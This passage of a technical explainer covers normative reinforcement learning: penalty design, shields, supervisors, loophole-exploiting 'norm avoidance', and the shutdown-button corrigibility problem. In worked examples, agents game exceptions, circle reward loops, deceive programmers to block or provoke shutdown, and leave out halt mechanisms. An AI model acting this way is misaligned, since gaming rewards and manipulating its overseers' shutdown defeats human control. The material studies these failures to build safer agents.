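- ♢(at tree ∧ extract), with a reward of −100.
- ♢(at tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has wood), with a reward of +100.

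The first time the merchant extracts wood, both formulas come true and the two amounts cancel out. If it extracts again while carrying wood, only the first formula comes true, and it loses 100 points. The trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

The exception reintroduces a positive reward into a method designed to do without one. But every step that satisfies the exception also satisfies the violation specification, so whenever the bolt adds 100 points, it also subtracts 100. The merchant therefore gains nothing by waiting, and repeating the permitted act earns only the task's own reward for wood. This safeguard depends on the amounts. If the exception's reward were 110, each permitted extraction would add a net 10 points, and the merchant would have a reason to seek out occasions for it.

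A designer can avoid the need for a cancelling reward by writing the exception into the violation specification, as ♢(at tree ∧ extract ∧ has wood). In 2022, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni judged this approach possible but tedious, since every norm must then list all its exceptions. Keeping the permission separate lets a designer switch it on later. In the 2025 paper, the permission took effect only after 15 steps, with a penalty of 88.1 and an equal reward to cancel it. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it, took wood from the second and left the remaining trees alone.

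### Deadlines

The last of the 2024 case studies gives a penalty of 50 for violating the sundown rule, where a violation is specified as ♢(home ∧ (¬market U sundown)). The trained merchant took a shorter, less profitable route and reached the market in time.

Under such an "until" rule, a merchant that first reaches the market at the step when the sun goes down is too late, because the formula requires a visit at an earlier step. If the episode ends before sundown, there is no violation even if the merchant never went to the market. A designer who wants a visit in every run would need a different formula.

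A deadline also delays the punishment for a mistake. The merchant makes its mistake when it chooses the long road, but it isn't penalized until sunset. If sunset is 20 steps away and γ is 0.9, a penalty of 50 counts for only 6.1 points in a decision made at home. The merchant also has to work out which of its earlier steps led to the loss.

In Pac-Man, the rule that the agent must eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 is a deadline of this kind. When Neufeld and colleagues gave agents a list of relevant facts about the game, such as the positions of the ghosts, and trained them with proximal policy optimisation, penalties reduced violations from 0.73 to 0.06 per game. For agents that learned from images with deep Q-learning, violations fell only to 0.14 per game, and these agents won 65 per cent of their games, compared with 84 per cent for agents without norms. When the ban on eating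 ghosts also applied, training from images produced no policy that performed well. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the penalty for eating a ghost comes immediately, while the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100.

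## How large the punishment must be, and what can replace it

In the 2025 experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant circled near home because its only norm was to stay out of dangerous areas, and every road to the market led through one. This is the right behaviour if avoiding danger matters more than anything else. A designer who wants the goods delivered with as little danger as possible might try a smaller penalty, but there may be no penalty size that achieves this.

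Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose the merchant has three options, with the discounting already done:

| What the merchant does | Task reward | Dangerous areas entered | Misses the sundown deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| circles at home | 0 | 0 | yes |
| takes the safer road | 50 | 1 | no |
| takes the richer road | 110 | 2 | no |

With a penalty of p for each dangerous area, staying at home is worth 0, the safer road is worth 50 − p, and the richer road is worth 110 − 2p. The richer road is best when p is below 55 and staying at home is best when p is above 55, so no penalty makes the safer road the best option.

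Adding the duty to reach the market before sundown changes this. If the penalty for missing the deadline is q, staying at home is worth −q. The safer road is worth more than the richer one if p > 60, and more than staying at home if q > p − 50. Penalties of p = 61 and q = 12 meet both conditions. With more norms and more routes, penalties that work become hard to find by hand.

### Computing penalties from a ranking

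The 2025 paper introduces the *ordered normative restraining bolt*. The designer specifies what counts as violating each norm and ranks the norms, and a program computes the penalties before training starts.

It treats each norm as a separate objective, with its own count of violations. To find the policy the agent should learn, the program first keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations of the top-ranked norm, where violations that happen later count for less. Among these it keeps the ones with the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the list. In the example, if the deadline ranks first, only the two roads remain, and the ban on danger then rules out the more dangerous one. If the ban ranks first, the merchant should stay at home.

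Next, the program finds the other policies that the agent might choose instead of this one. It does this by computing the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties. It can ignore every policy outside this set.

The last step is a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear conditions. Write V(π) for the expected task return of a policy π and Nᵢ(π) for its expected discounted number of violations of norm i. If π* is the policy that the ranking picks out, the program solves

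minimise r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

so that V(π*) − Σ rᵢNᵢ(π*) ≥ V(π) − Σ rᵢNᵢ(π) + ε for every other policy π in the hull,

with every rᵢ above 0. The small number ε is the margin by which π* must win. For the made-up merchant, the solution is just over 60 for danger and just over 10 for the deadline.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy fitting the ranking always exists, and that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties fits it. Without a ranking, they can guarantee a policy that minimises violations of every norm only if every state has an action that is best for all the norms at once. The ranking removes that condition by settling conflicts between norms. However, the guarantee covers only the optimal policy, which an agent may not have found when training stops. Using the smallest sufficient penalties also leaves little room for error, because the desired policy may score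 no more than ε higher than the next-best policy.

In the experiment, the deadline ranked above the ban on danger. The program returned a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. After 10,000 episodes of training, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market before sundown and avoided the second area, although the road through it had more resources. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, as in the made-up example. A penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm, and a merchant that misses the deadline by staying at home earns nothing from its task.

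For the pacifist rules, the program returned penalties of 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for failing to unload under attack. These are a little over half the 5 and 120 that the researchers chose by hand in 2024, and the merchant behaved the same way with either set. The program also returned the penalty of 88.1 for extracting wood, a little below the 100 chosen by hand.

Keeping the norms separate also lets a designer suspend a norm by setting its penalty to zero and restore it later, because the agent learns a separate table of estimates for each norm. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but doesn't have to recompute the hull.

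Computing the hull takes the most work. In the worst case the hull contains every policy, and the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The delivery cart, with 2 actions and 8 states, has 256 policies. Attaching a two-state automaton raises that to 65,536. For the merchant's two norms, deadline and danger, on one small map, the computation took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and needed a machine with up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

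### Searching for penalties with neural networks

Pac-Man has far too many states for this computation. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties by trial instead, and they also gave up strict rankings. They illustrate the problem with strict rankings using a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Leaving the garage always carries some risk of a collision and staying inside carries none, so the car stays parked, however small the risk. Better-computed penalties would not help, because the ranking itself requires the car to stay parked.

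In the new method, the designer writes a formula for scoring trained agents, and the search looks for the penalties that produce the highest score. The researchers used

ζ = (average return ÷ highest possible return) + Σ bʷ × (share of possible violations avoided),

where the sum runs over the norms and w is a norm's rank, higher for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. A very large b brings back the strict ranking, but they set b to 10. For norms of rank 1 and 2, avoiding one more percentage point of the possible violations of the upper norm then adds 100 × 0.01 = 1 to the score, as much as avoiding ten more points for the lower norm. When they looked at larger values of b for one set of rules, compliance with the upper norm improved only slightly, while compliance with the lower norm became much worse.

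For each set of rules, the search tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. Each trial involved training five agents and scoring each over 1,000 games. The networks received the current state of every automaton, along with either 83 facts about the game or images of the screen.

The Pac-Man maze contains 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets, which make the ghosts edible for a while. Eating a ghost earns 200 points. To enforce a ban on eating ghosts, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, about eight times that reward. Agents without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, while agents with the penalty ate fewer than one per hundred games. The penalty lowered the average score from about 1,490 to about 850 but slightly raised the share of games won, from 84 to 93 per cent with deep Q-learning and from 85 to 89 per cent with proximal policy optimisation. The agents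 kept playing despite the large penalty because Pac-Man, unlike the merchant, can reach its goal without breaking the rule.

A harder test combined the ban with a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. The best an agent can do is eat exactly one ghost, early in the game.

| Agents | Missed the duty (per game) | Broke the ban (per game) | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| no norms, deep Q-learning | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% |
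| no norms, proximal policy optimisation | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| both norms, deep Q-learning | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| both norms, proximal policy optimisation | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |

Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation came close to the ideal. Agents trained with deep Q-learning lost most of their games under the same penalties, which had been found by a search using proximal policy optimisation. The penalties define the same best policy for both methods, so the gap comes from how well each method learned it. Deep Q-learning agents won 77 per cent of their games when the rule about standing still after eating a ghost was added and the penalties came from a separate search. This suggests that the conflict between the norms was not what caused the earlier losses.

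Agents can also give up more than a rule demands. When the norms permitted Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one, agents trained by proximal policy optimisation ate the blue ghost 0.7 times per game, compared with 1.8 without norms. The researchers think these agents had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Agents trained by deep Q-learning made full use of the permission.

The search is not guaranteed to find the best penalties. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core, so a search with 500 such agents takes about 2,500 core-hours. As a check, the researchers also ran the search on the merchant's map. It found different penalties from those computed exactly, but the merchant learned the same behaviour. The researchers also warn that a faulty labelling program would punish innocent acts and miss real violations.

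### Blocking actions instead of punishing them

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and remove the actions that would break a rule. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes shields, which do this for safety rules. Before the agent starts, a program uses a simplified model of the environment and a rule written in temporal logic to work out which actions have more than a set probability of leading to an unsafe state. The shield then removes those actions from the agent's choices.

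This avoids the problem of choosing a penalty. It also gives no reward for compliance that the agent could collect by waiting. However, the designer needs both a model that predicts the consequences of actions and a rule the agent can keep. On the merchant's map, a shield against entering dangerous areas would keep the merchant at home, no matter how much its goods were worth.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a filter that needs no model of the environment. It works alongside an agent that has already finished training. At each step:

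1. The supervisor translates the current situation into a list of facts and the norms into rules of *defeasible deontic logic*. In this logic, a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it.
2. A theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the best of the rest according to its own estimates.
4. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by the norms it keeps and breaks, and allows only the "lesser evil". It also saves a report of the violation.

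The designer has to connect the words in the norms to the agent's actions. Pac-Man can move in four directions or stop, but it has no action called "eat a ghost". So the norms must include statements such as "moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach to the north". In return for this work, the designer can change the norms without retraining the agent.

The researchers tested the supervisor on a large maze, with 100 games per setting. Under supervision, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate none and won 92 games, compared with about 1.7 ghosts per game and 87 wins on its own. In a version that banned eating only the blue ghost, the researchers found from the violation reports that Pac-Man might be unable to comply in four places. They had to add a rule themselves to keep him away from those places, because the agent learns nothing from the supervisor.

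Supervision did serious damage on a smaller maze. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) trained agents for 9,000 games on a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost, then tested them over 1,000 more. Some agents learned only from the game's score, while others also received a penalty whenever the theorem prover classed their action as forbidden.

| Training | Supervisor during the test | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
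|---|---|---|---|
| score only | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| score only | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| score and penalties | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| score and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Neufeld explains the drop in wins using the example of a car that has planned a route along a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and it has to turn back. If it had known about the ban when planning, it would have chosen another route. Neufeld later added a worse case, in which the street leading to the private road is one-way, so the car must either enter the private road or reverse illegally. A supervised agent cannot learn to avoid such traps, because the supervisor acts only after training and only on the next action.

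A shield that looks further ahead could block the turn into the one-way street. Keeping a filter in place during training might also help, since the agent would learn that the private road slows it down. But if every action in some state breaks a rule, and the agent isn't penalized for breaking rules, its reward still gives it no reason to avoid that state. Penalties during training give it one, which is why the combination did best in the table.

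### Penalties whose size does not matter

Under one of the two methods Neufeld tested, the size of the penalty could not matter for the penalised agents in that experiment. The agent keeps one table of estimates for the norms and another for the task. In each state, it finds the actions with the best estimate in the norm table, then chooses the one among them with the best estimate for the task. Multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies every value in the norm table by ten, which leaves their order unchanged. The restraining bolt needs carefully chosen penalties because it adds them to the task reward.

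The drawback is that norms always take priority over the task, so the self-driving car stays in its garage under this method too. Neufeld acknowledges that the technique cannot let an urgent task outweigh a norm.

It also treated all violations alike. In the first dangerous area, the merchant broke a rule whatever it did, so fighting and handing over its goods brought the same penalty. It fought because that was better for its task. In 2024, Neufeld added a count of the norms that each action breaks. Among actions that are equally good in the norm table, the agent now prefers those that break the fewest norms, so the merchant handed over its goods. On a map with four dangerous areas, it entered one it could have avoided, because the way around led through two others.

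Calling the theorem prover at every step slows training. Neufeld cut training time by more than 99 per cent by working out the answers in advance and storing them in a table. But the logic cannot represent time, so neither the supervisor nor this form of training can handle deadlines.

### Improving a policy under an obligation

Another approach is to make obedience a condition the policy must meet, rather than something the agent weighs against its task. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with a variant of policy improvement. The ordinary version calculates the value of each state under the current policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps. The variant also checks the obligation in each round, so that the search for more reward stays among policies that satisfy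 it.

They express obligations in a logic of probabilities, for example "with probability at least 0.5, the agent eventually reaches the goal and avoids the pit". Such a threshold solves the problem of the parked car. If the obligation is to keep the probability of a collision below one in a million per trip, the car may leave the garage whenever it can meet that limit.

The method needs a model of the environment to calculate the probabilities. Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Makarova and Abbas suggest that engineers can often derive it from the failure rates of a system's components. They prove that the method reaches a local optimum, which may not be the best policy that satisfies the obligation. For instance, reaching a better policy might require changing what the agent does in two states at once, when either change alone would break the obligation.

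### What a single reward can express

In 2016, David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman proposed reinforcement learning as a framework for ethical decisions. Makarova and Abbas point out that some of the same researchers later contributed to work showing that a single reward number cannot capture some common goals. They give the example of a robot that helps an elderly person at home. It is easy to write a reward for finishing tasks quickly, but much harder to write one that also accounts for the expectation that breakfast usually follows the shower, that medication follows breakfast except on fasting days, and that the person may linger over coffee.

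A simpler case shows that some goals are impossible to express, not just difficult. Suppose the delivery cart meets pedestrians at two places in a row and can pass them on the left or the right. The rule is to use the same side at both places, so only "left, left" and "right, right" are acceptable.

A reward that depends only on the current place and the side chosen there cannot make both acceptable policies, "left, left" and "right, right", optimal without also making the mixed ones optimal. If "left, left" is optimal, left must be at least as good as right at each place, and if "right, right" is also optimal, the reverse must hold too. The two sides are then equally good everywhere, so "left, right" is also optimal.

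An automaton can supply the missing memory, as with the merchant's sundown rule. If it records which side the cart used first, the designer can penalize switching sides.

But an automaton checks one run at a time, and a limit on probability concerns many runs. If the cart may have a collision on at most one trip in a thousand, a single trip with a collision does not show that it broke the limit. The designer can only set a penalty for each collision and hope that the resulting risk is acceptable. Suppose the merchant's three options are now routes for the cart, with task rewards of 0, 50 and 110 and collision risks of 0, 1 and 2 in a thousand. The middle route has the highest reward within the limit, but no penalty makes the cart choose it. The penalty would have to be below 50,000 points for the cart to prefer the middle route to staying put, and above 60,000 for it to prefer the middle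 route to the riskiest one.

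## How agents change whether a rule applies

Designers add rewards and penalties so that an agent complies whenever a rule applies, but the agent often has some influence over whether the rule applies. For example, a delivery cart that loses time at every occupied crossing can look for a route with fewer pedestrians. Whether this earns it more reward depends on how the designer set the rewards and penalties.

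Suppose the trigger occurs on a fraction b of the agent's steps, the agent always complies, and complying costs it c points each time in lost task reward. Leaving discounting aside, the norm then changes the agent's average reward per step by one of three amounts:

- r − cb, if the designer gives r for every step without a violation.
- (r − c)b, if the designer gives r only for complying when the trigger occurs.
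- −cb, if the designer punishes violations, since an agent that always complies never pays the penalty.

In this example, c = 2 and r = 5, and the cart can choose between a quiet street, where it meets a pedestrian on 10% of steps, and a busy street, where it meets one on 30%.

| What the designer does | Average per step | Quiet street (b = 0.1) | Busy street (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rewards every step without a violation | r − cb | **4.8** | 4.4 |
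| rewards only stops for pedestrians | (r − c)b | 0.3 | **0.9** |
| punishes violations | −cb | **−0.2** | −0.6 |

If the designer rewards every step without a violation, or punishes violations, the cart loses 2 points for each pedestrian, so the quiet street is better. The steady reward also gives the cart a reason to procrastinate, but that reward is the same on both streets.

Rewarding the cart only when it stops for a pedestrian removes the reward it collects on empty streets. But each pedestrian then brings it a net 3 points, so it does best to circle a busy crossing. Lowering the reward r doesn't solve this. The cart stops only if r is larger than c, the points it loses by stopping, and in that case it gains from meeting more pedestrians.

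Avoiding a rule's trigger is often harmless, as when a car takes quieter streets. It is worse when the rule exists for someone's benefit. A robot that must help anyone who calls out to it could avoid the work by staying out of earshot.

Exceptions give the agent another way to lower b, because a norm binds only on steps where its trigger holds and no exception does. An agent that can cause an exception can then do the forbidden thing without a penalty.

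### Using an exception as a loophole

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *norm avoidance* for an agent that follows the formal rules but escapes a norm's purpose through a loophole. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), gives a human example. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because some people wanted a way round the restrictions on going outside. They broke no rule, and Alcaraz doubts that a law could stop them without also stopping genuine dog lovers. He also thinks people have a right to adopt a dog for whatever reason. He argues that artificial agents have no such rights, so their designers can ask more of them.

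His artificial example is a Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. In the version of the game that Neufeld and colleagues used to test their normative supervisor, Pac-Man loses 1 point per step and gains 200 for eating a ghost. It could therefore walk 50 extra steps to get next to an edible orange ghost and still gain 150 points. The exception was meant for emergencies, but it makes hunting orange ghosts worthwhile. Raising the penalty for eating ghosts changes nothing, because a Pac-Man that eats ghosts only under the exception never incurs the penalty.

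Alcaraz argues that it would be unwise to rely on flawless norms, because programmers have often overlooked conceptual flaws such as integer overflows and biased data. This answers the possible objection that the designer should have written a better exception, such as one that covers only a ghost that has Pac-Man cornered.

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed exceptions to obligations in the 1990s. According to Alcaraz, they held that an exception removes the obligation, so there is nothing left to violate. On a rival view, the obligation stands and acting against it is still a violation, even if the act is permitted. On the first view, a Pac-Man that hunts orange ghosts has done nothing worse than one cornered by a ghost. Later deontic logicians therefore asked whether the agent controls the condition that creates the exception.

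### What counts as norm avoidance

Alcaraz builds his definition on the difference between violating a norm and not complying with it. An exception *defeats* a norm when the exception's condition holds. An agent that acts against an undefeated norm violates it. An agent that acts against a defeated norm fails to comply but commits no violation. This non-compliance counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

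1. Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent cannot reach its goal by a path that complies.
2. The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every other compliant path to that goal would have defeated the norm too.

Alcaraz presumably means that either excuse is enough. His wording, read strictly, requires both, but then it would be wrong to behave in ways that he marks as correct in his own test cases.

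The first excuse requires a test of who defeated the norm. The agent learns an extra table, Q_D, with an entry for each state s, action a and norm n. An entry of 0 means that the norm will stay in force and −1 means that an exception is certain to defeat it. The agent is responsible for the defeat if it takes action a when some other available action x has a higher value:

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n).

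Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor with an orange ghost to the east. Moving east has a value of −0.9 and moving west −0.2. If Pac-Man moves east, it is responsible for the exception that follows. If a ghost has it cornered and every move has a value of −1, it is not responsible. The program stores this judgment, so a Pac-Man that chose to move east is still responsible even if it waits a few steps before it eats.

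Ordinary Q-learning would add up the "norm defeated" signal over all later steps. An agent on a long road would then look more responsible than one on a short road simply because the norm stayed defeated for longer. Alcaraz avoids this by passing back the lowest value on the path instead of the sum.

The test becomes very strict when outcomes are uncertain. In a maze with randomly moving ghosts, almost every move changes the chance of meeting an orange one. If Pac-Man takes a slightly riskier corridor to reach a food pellet and meets an orange ghost there, it counts as responsible under the test, even though it was not looking for one.

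### Three remedies and six cases

Neufeld's method keeps one table of estimates for the norms and another for the task, and ranks the first above the second. Alcaraz's remedies all extend this method to more than two objectives, with a table for each objective.

- **Lex** ranks avoiding violations first, then complying with norms that the agent itself defeated, then reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two objectives just above reward: reaching as many goals as possible and, below that, complying with every norm, whoever defeated it.
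- **Lex-O** uses the order of Lex-C but is more lenient about norms the agent defeated. It excuses non-compliance if the agent had earlier taken the best path to some goal and could expect to comply fully along it.

To test them, Alcaraz varied whether the agent itself defeats the norm, whether a compliant path to the goal exists, and whether a second goal gives the agent a reason to defeat the norm. Two of the eight combinations are impossible. He built a small environment without chance events for each of the other six and illustrated each with a story.

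| Case | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no detour. | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. The same, but there is a longer detour. | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3. An energy manager may buy from the national grid only if it has drawn less than its optimum from a shared pool. It could draw less on purpose. | draw the optimum, buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
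| 4. The same, but it can draw less in order to share energy with neighbours, which is a second goal. | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| 5. A tram may speed only if it is late. It could make itself late by waiting for more passengers. | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6. The same, but serving a busy stop is a second goal, and the tram can make up the time at the next stop. | wait, then keep to the limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

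When a method rated two paths equally good, Alcaraz counted the worse one. Lex fails in the second case because the car did not block the road, so driving on the pavement is neither a violation nor non-compliance with a norm that the car defeated. The car therefore takes the route with more reward.

The fourth case is open to dispute. Alcaraz thinks a manager with a good reason for drawing less energy may also benefit from the exception. He adds that anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C, which would then get all six cases right. Lex-O would then get only five.

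These results are weak evidence about larger problems. The cases come from the same distinctions as the definition, so they mainly confirm that the rankings implement it. The comparison agent ignores norms and breaks them outright in the third, fourth and sixth cases. An agent that had learned to avoid violations but not loopholes would have been a more informative comparison. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the goal states. Alcaraz points out that two agents could create exceptions for each other, and neither would then be at fault under his test of responsibility.

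### A button that switches the agent off

"Shut down if somebody presses the button" is a conditional norm too, and the press is its trigger. A simple program has no way to influence the press. A more capable agent might disable the button or persuade people not to use it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyse this as the simplest case of a wider problem, which is how to build an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They list five requirements:

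1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. Any new agents or programs that it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In this model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. An example with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Normal operation is worth 10 points, the programmers press the button with probability 0.4, and the agent receives h points for shutting down if they press it. The agent can deceive the programmers to lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Either deception takes effort away from its normal work, which is then worth 9 points.

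| First action | Expected value |
|---|---|
| leave the programmers alone | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4h |
| discourage the press | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1h |
| provoke the press | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9h |

If h is below 7, the agent does best to discourage the button press. If h is above 10.2, it does better to provoke the press than to leave the programmers alone. Soares and colleagues prove that such limits exist for any manipulation of this kind. They consider a high h especially dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make somebody press it. The safe range between the limits narrows as the agent gives up less to carry out the manipulation, and shrinks to the single value h = 10 as that loss approaches zero.

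This is the same problem as the cart's choice of street, with the probability of a press in place of b. Complying reduces the agent's reward by c = 10 − h, the difference between carrying on and shutting down. The agent gains by avoiding the trigger if c is positive and by seeking it if c is negative.

### Paying back the cost of compliance

Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford proposed using a compensating reward to cancel an agent's incentive to change whether a rule applies. LessWrong's *Utility indifference* describes his report as the first technical proposal for any part of the problem, though an unsuccessful one.

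For the cart, compensation means paying it c each time the trigger occurs, whether or not it complies. If the designer also punishes violations, the average change in reward per step is

−cb + cb = 0,

whatever b is. The cart no longer gains by choosing either street. It still has a reason to stop, because stopping for a pedestrian brings 2 − 2 = 0 points, while driving on with a penalty of 5 brings 2 − 5 = −3.

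It matters that the payment depends on the trigger rather than on compliance. If the designer rewards only the stops and sets r = c, b also drops out of the average, but stopping and driving on are then equally good.

The reward for stopping also has to match what the cart actually loses by stopping. If the designer gives 2.5 points per pedestrian when the cart loses only 2 by stopping, the cart will seek out pedestrians again. Even a reward that is right on average can be wrong in a particular situation. A cart waiting for its next order loses nothing by standing still, so it could park in front of a busy crossing and collect 2 points for each step on which somebody crosses.

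Soares and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that wins the lottery. It now has more to lose by shutting down, so a payment fixed in advance no longer makes it indifferent. In their version of Armstrong's method, the payment depends on the agent's first action a:

f(a) = (expected normal value if nobody presses, given a) − (expected shutdown value if somebody does, given a).

The agent receives f(a) on top of its shutdown value if somebody presses the button. In the example, an agent that leaves the programmers alone gets 10 points if nobody presses and h + (10 − h) = 10 if somebody does. An agent that deceives them in either way gets 9 points whether or not somebody presses, so deception now loses it a point, whatever h is. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down after a press and never gives up normal value just to make a press more or less likely.

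### Where indifference goes wrong

The same proof shows that, until someone has had the chance to press the button, the agent acts as if it believed nobody ever would. This causes two problems.

An agent with this belief has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose the project is worth 10 points with software that halts the machines when somebody presses the button, and 10.1 points without the halt, because that software is quicker to write. Without the halt, a shutdown would be a disaster, worth −100 points instead of 5. But the compensation rises from 5 to 110.1 points, so the agent gets 10.1 points even if somebody presses the button, and it leaves out the halt to gain 0.1 points. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still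 makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, and so take bad gambles.

The agent may also press its own button after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal value without a press is 10. The compensation makes the pressed case worth 10 as well. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected value from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin. An agent that cannot reach its button might instead commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that somebody else presses the button.

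Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from pressing the button after bad news. They consider the agent's failure to halt harder to fix, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the method.

Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button would still have an incentive to influence the programmers, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread. The objection also applies to norms with exceptions. A penalty for eating ghosts leaves the agent's reasons for eating them intact, and the exception gives it a way to act on those reasons.

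In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends an agent that seeks its own shutdown, which the third requirement rules out. Goldstein argues that designers can overcome the worry that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off.

### Interruptions during training

Soares and colleagues consider an agent that already knows how its actions affect the button. A learning agent can acquire the same incentives from experience. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. Fetching a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the designer values fetching more.

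Their solution redefines an interruption as a temporary switch to a built-in policy, which chooses the robot's actions when somebody presses the button. The learning program then processes the stop as if the robot had chosen it. The robot is *safely interruptible* if, as training continues, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Its update uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent does there. A forced stop therefore affects the estimate for stopping but not the estimate for carrying the box. Sarsa, a related method, uses the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next, so forced stops lower the estimates for all the actions that lead up to them. Orseau and Armstrong state that a simple modification makes Sarsa safe too.

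They also show that an agent will avoid interruptions if it learns to maximize its reward while taking them into account. In their example, γ is 0.5 and the agent can earn 0.9 at every step without interruption, for a total of 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. It could instead earn 1 at every step by passing through a state where it may be interrupted, for a total of 2 if it never is. If the interruptions there succeed at least half the time, the total for this second option falls below 1.75, so the agent chooses the first.

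The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the actions that an interruption would prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let a press of the button sometimes fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as training continues. If the cart's rule worked this way, a program would force the cart to stop for pedestrians, and the cart would not learn to avoid busy streets. But early in training it would sometimes drive through an occupied crossing, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

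Even after training, the cart would plan its routes as if pedestrians never delayed it, so it might choose a street where it would spend most of the day standing still. The normative supervisor has the same weakness.

Some rules apply in situations that the designer wants the agent to avoid. For example, a merchant that must hand over its goods when bandits attack should keep away from bandits. A reward that made up for the lost goods would give it less reason to avoid bandits.

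## Repeatable rewards and how to add reward safely

An agent that can collect a reward repeatedly without finishing its task may earn the most reward by never finishing, like the delivery cart that parks and collects reward for keeping the crossing rule. This can happen even without norms. Designers often add small rewards along the way, because otherwise the agent must reach the final reward by chance before it learns anything. Several well-known agents collected these small rewards and neglected the task.

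### A loop against a prize

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 has two options. It can walk round a loop of four steps and earn 1 point at the end of each lap, or it can walk 50 steps to a prize of 30 points, which ends the episode. With discounting, the loop is worth

γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴) = 0.9606/0.0394 ≈ 24.4.

The prize is worth 30γ⁵⁰ = 30 × 0.605 ≈ 18.2. The agent does best by staying on the loop forever, even though the prize is 30 times the reward for a lap.

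Each lap earns the agent 0.96 points and delays the prize by four steps, which lowers the prize's value by about 0.7 points. The agent therefore gains more by doing another lap before fetching the prize than by fetching it now. This is true after every lap, so the agent never has a reason to leave.

A different discount factor doesn't help either. A low γ makes the distant prize almost worthless, and a high γ gives more weight to the endless series of laps. The prize compares best with the loop at γ ≈ 0.979, where it is still worth only 92 per cent as much. At γ = 0.99, the designer could get the agent off the loop by raising the prize above about 40.3 points or moving it to within 20 steps. But the designer would have to know that the loop exists, and in the cases below the designers apparently did not expect one.

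### A bicycle, a footballer and two boats

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned reward whenever it moved closer to the goal and lost nothing when it moved away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

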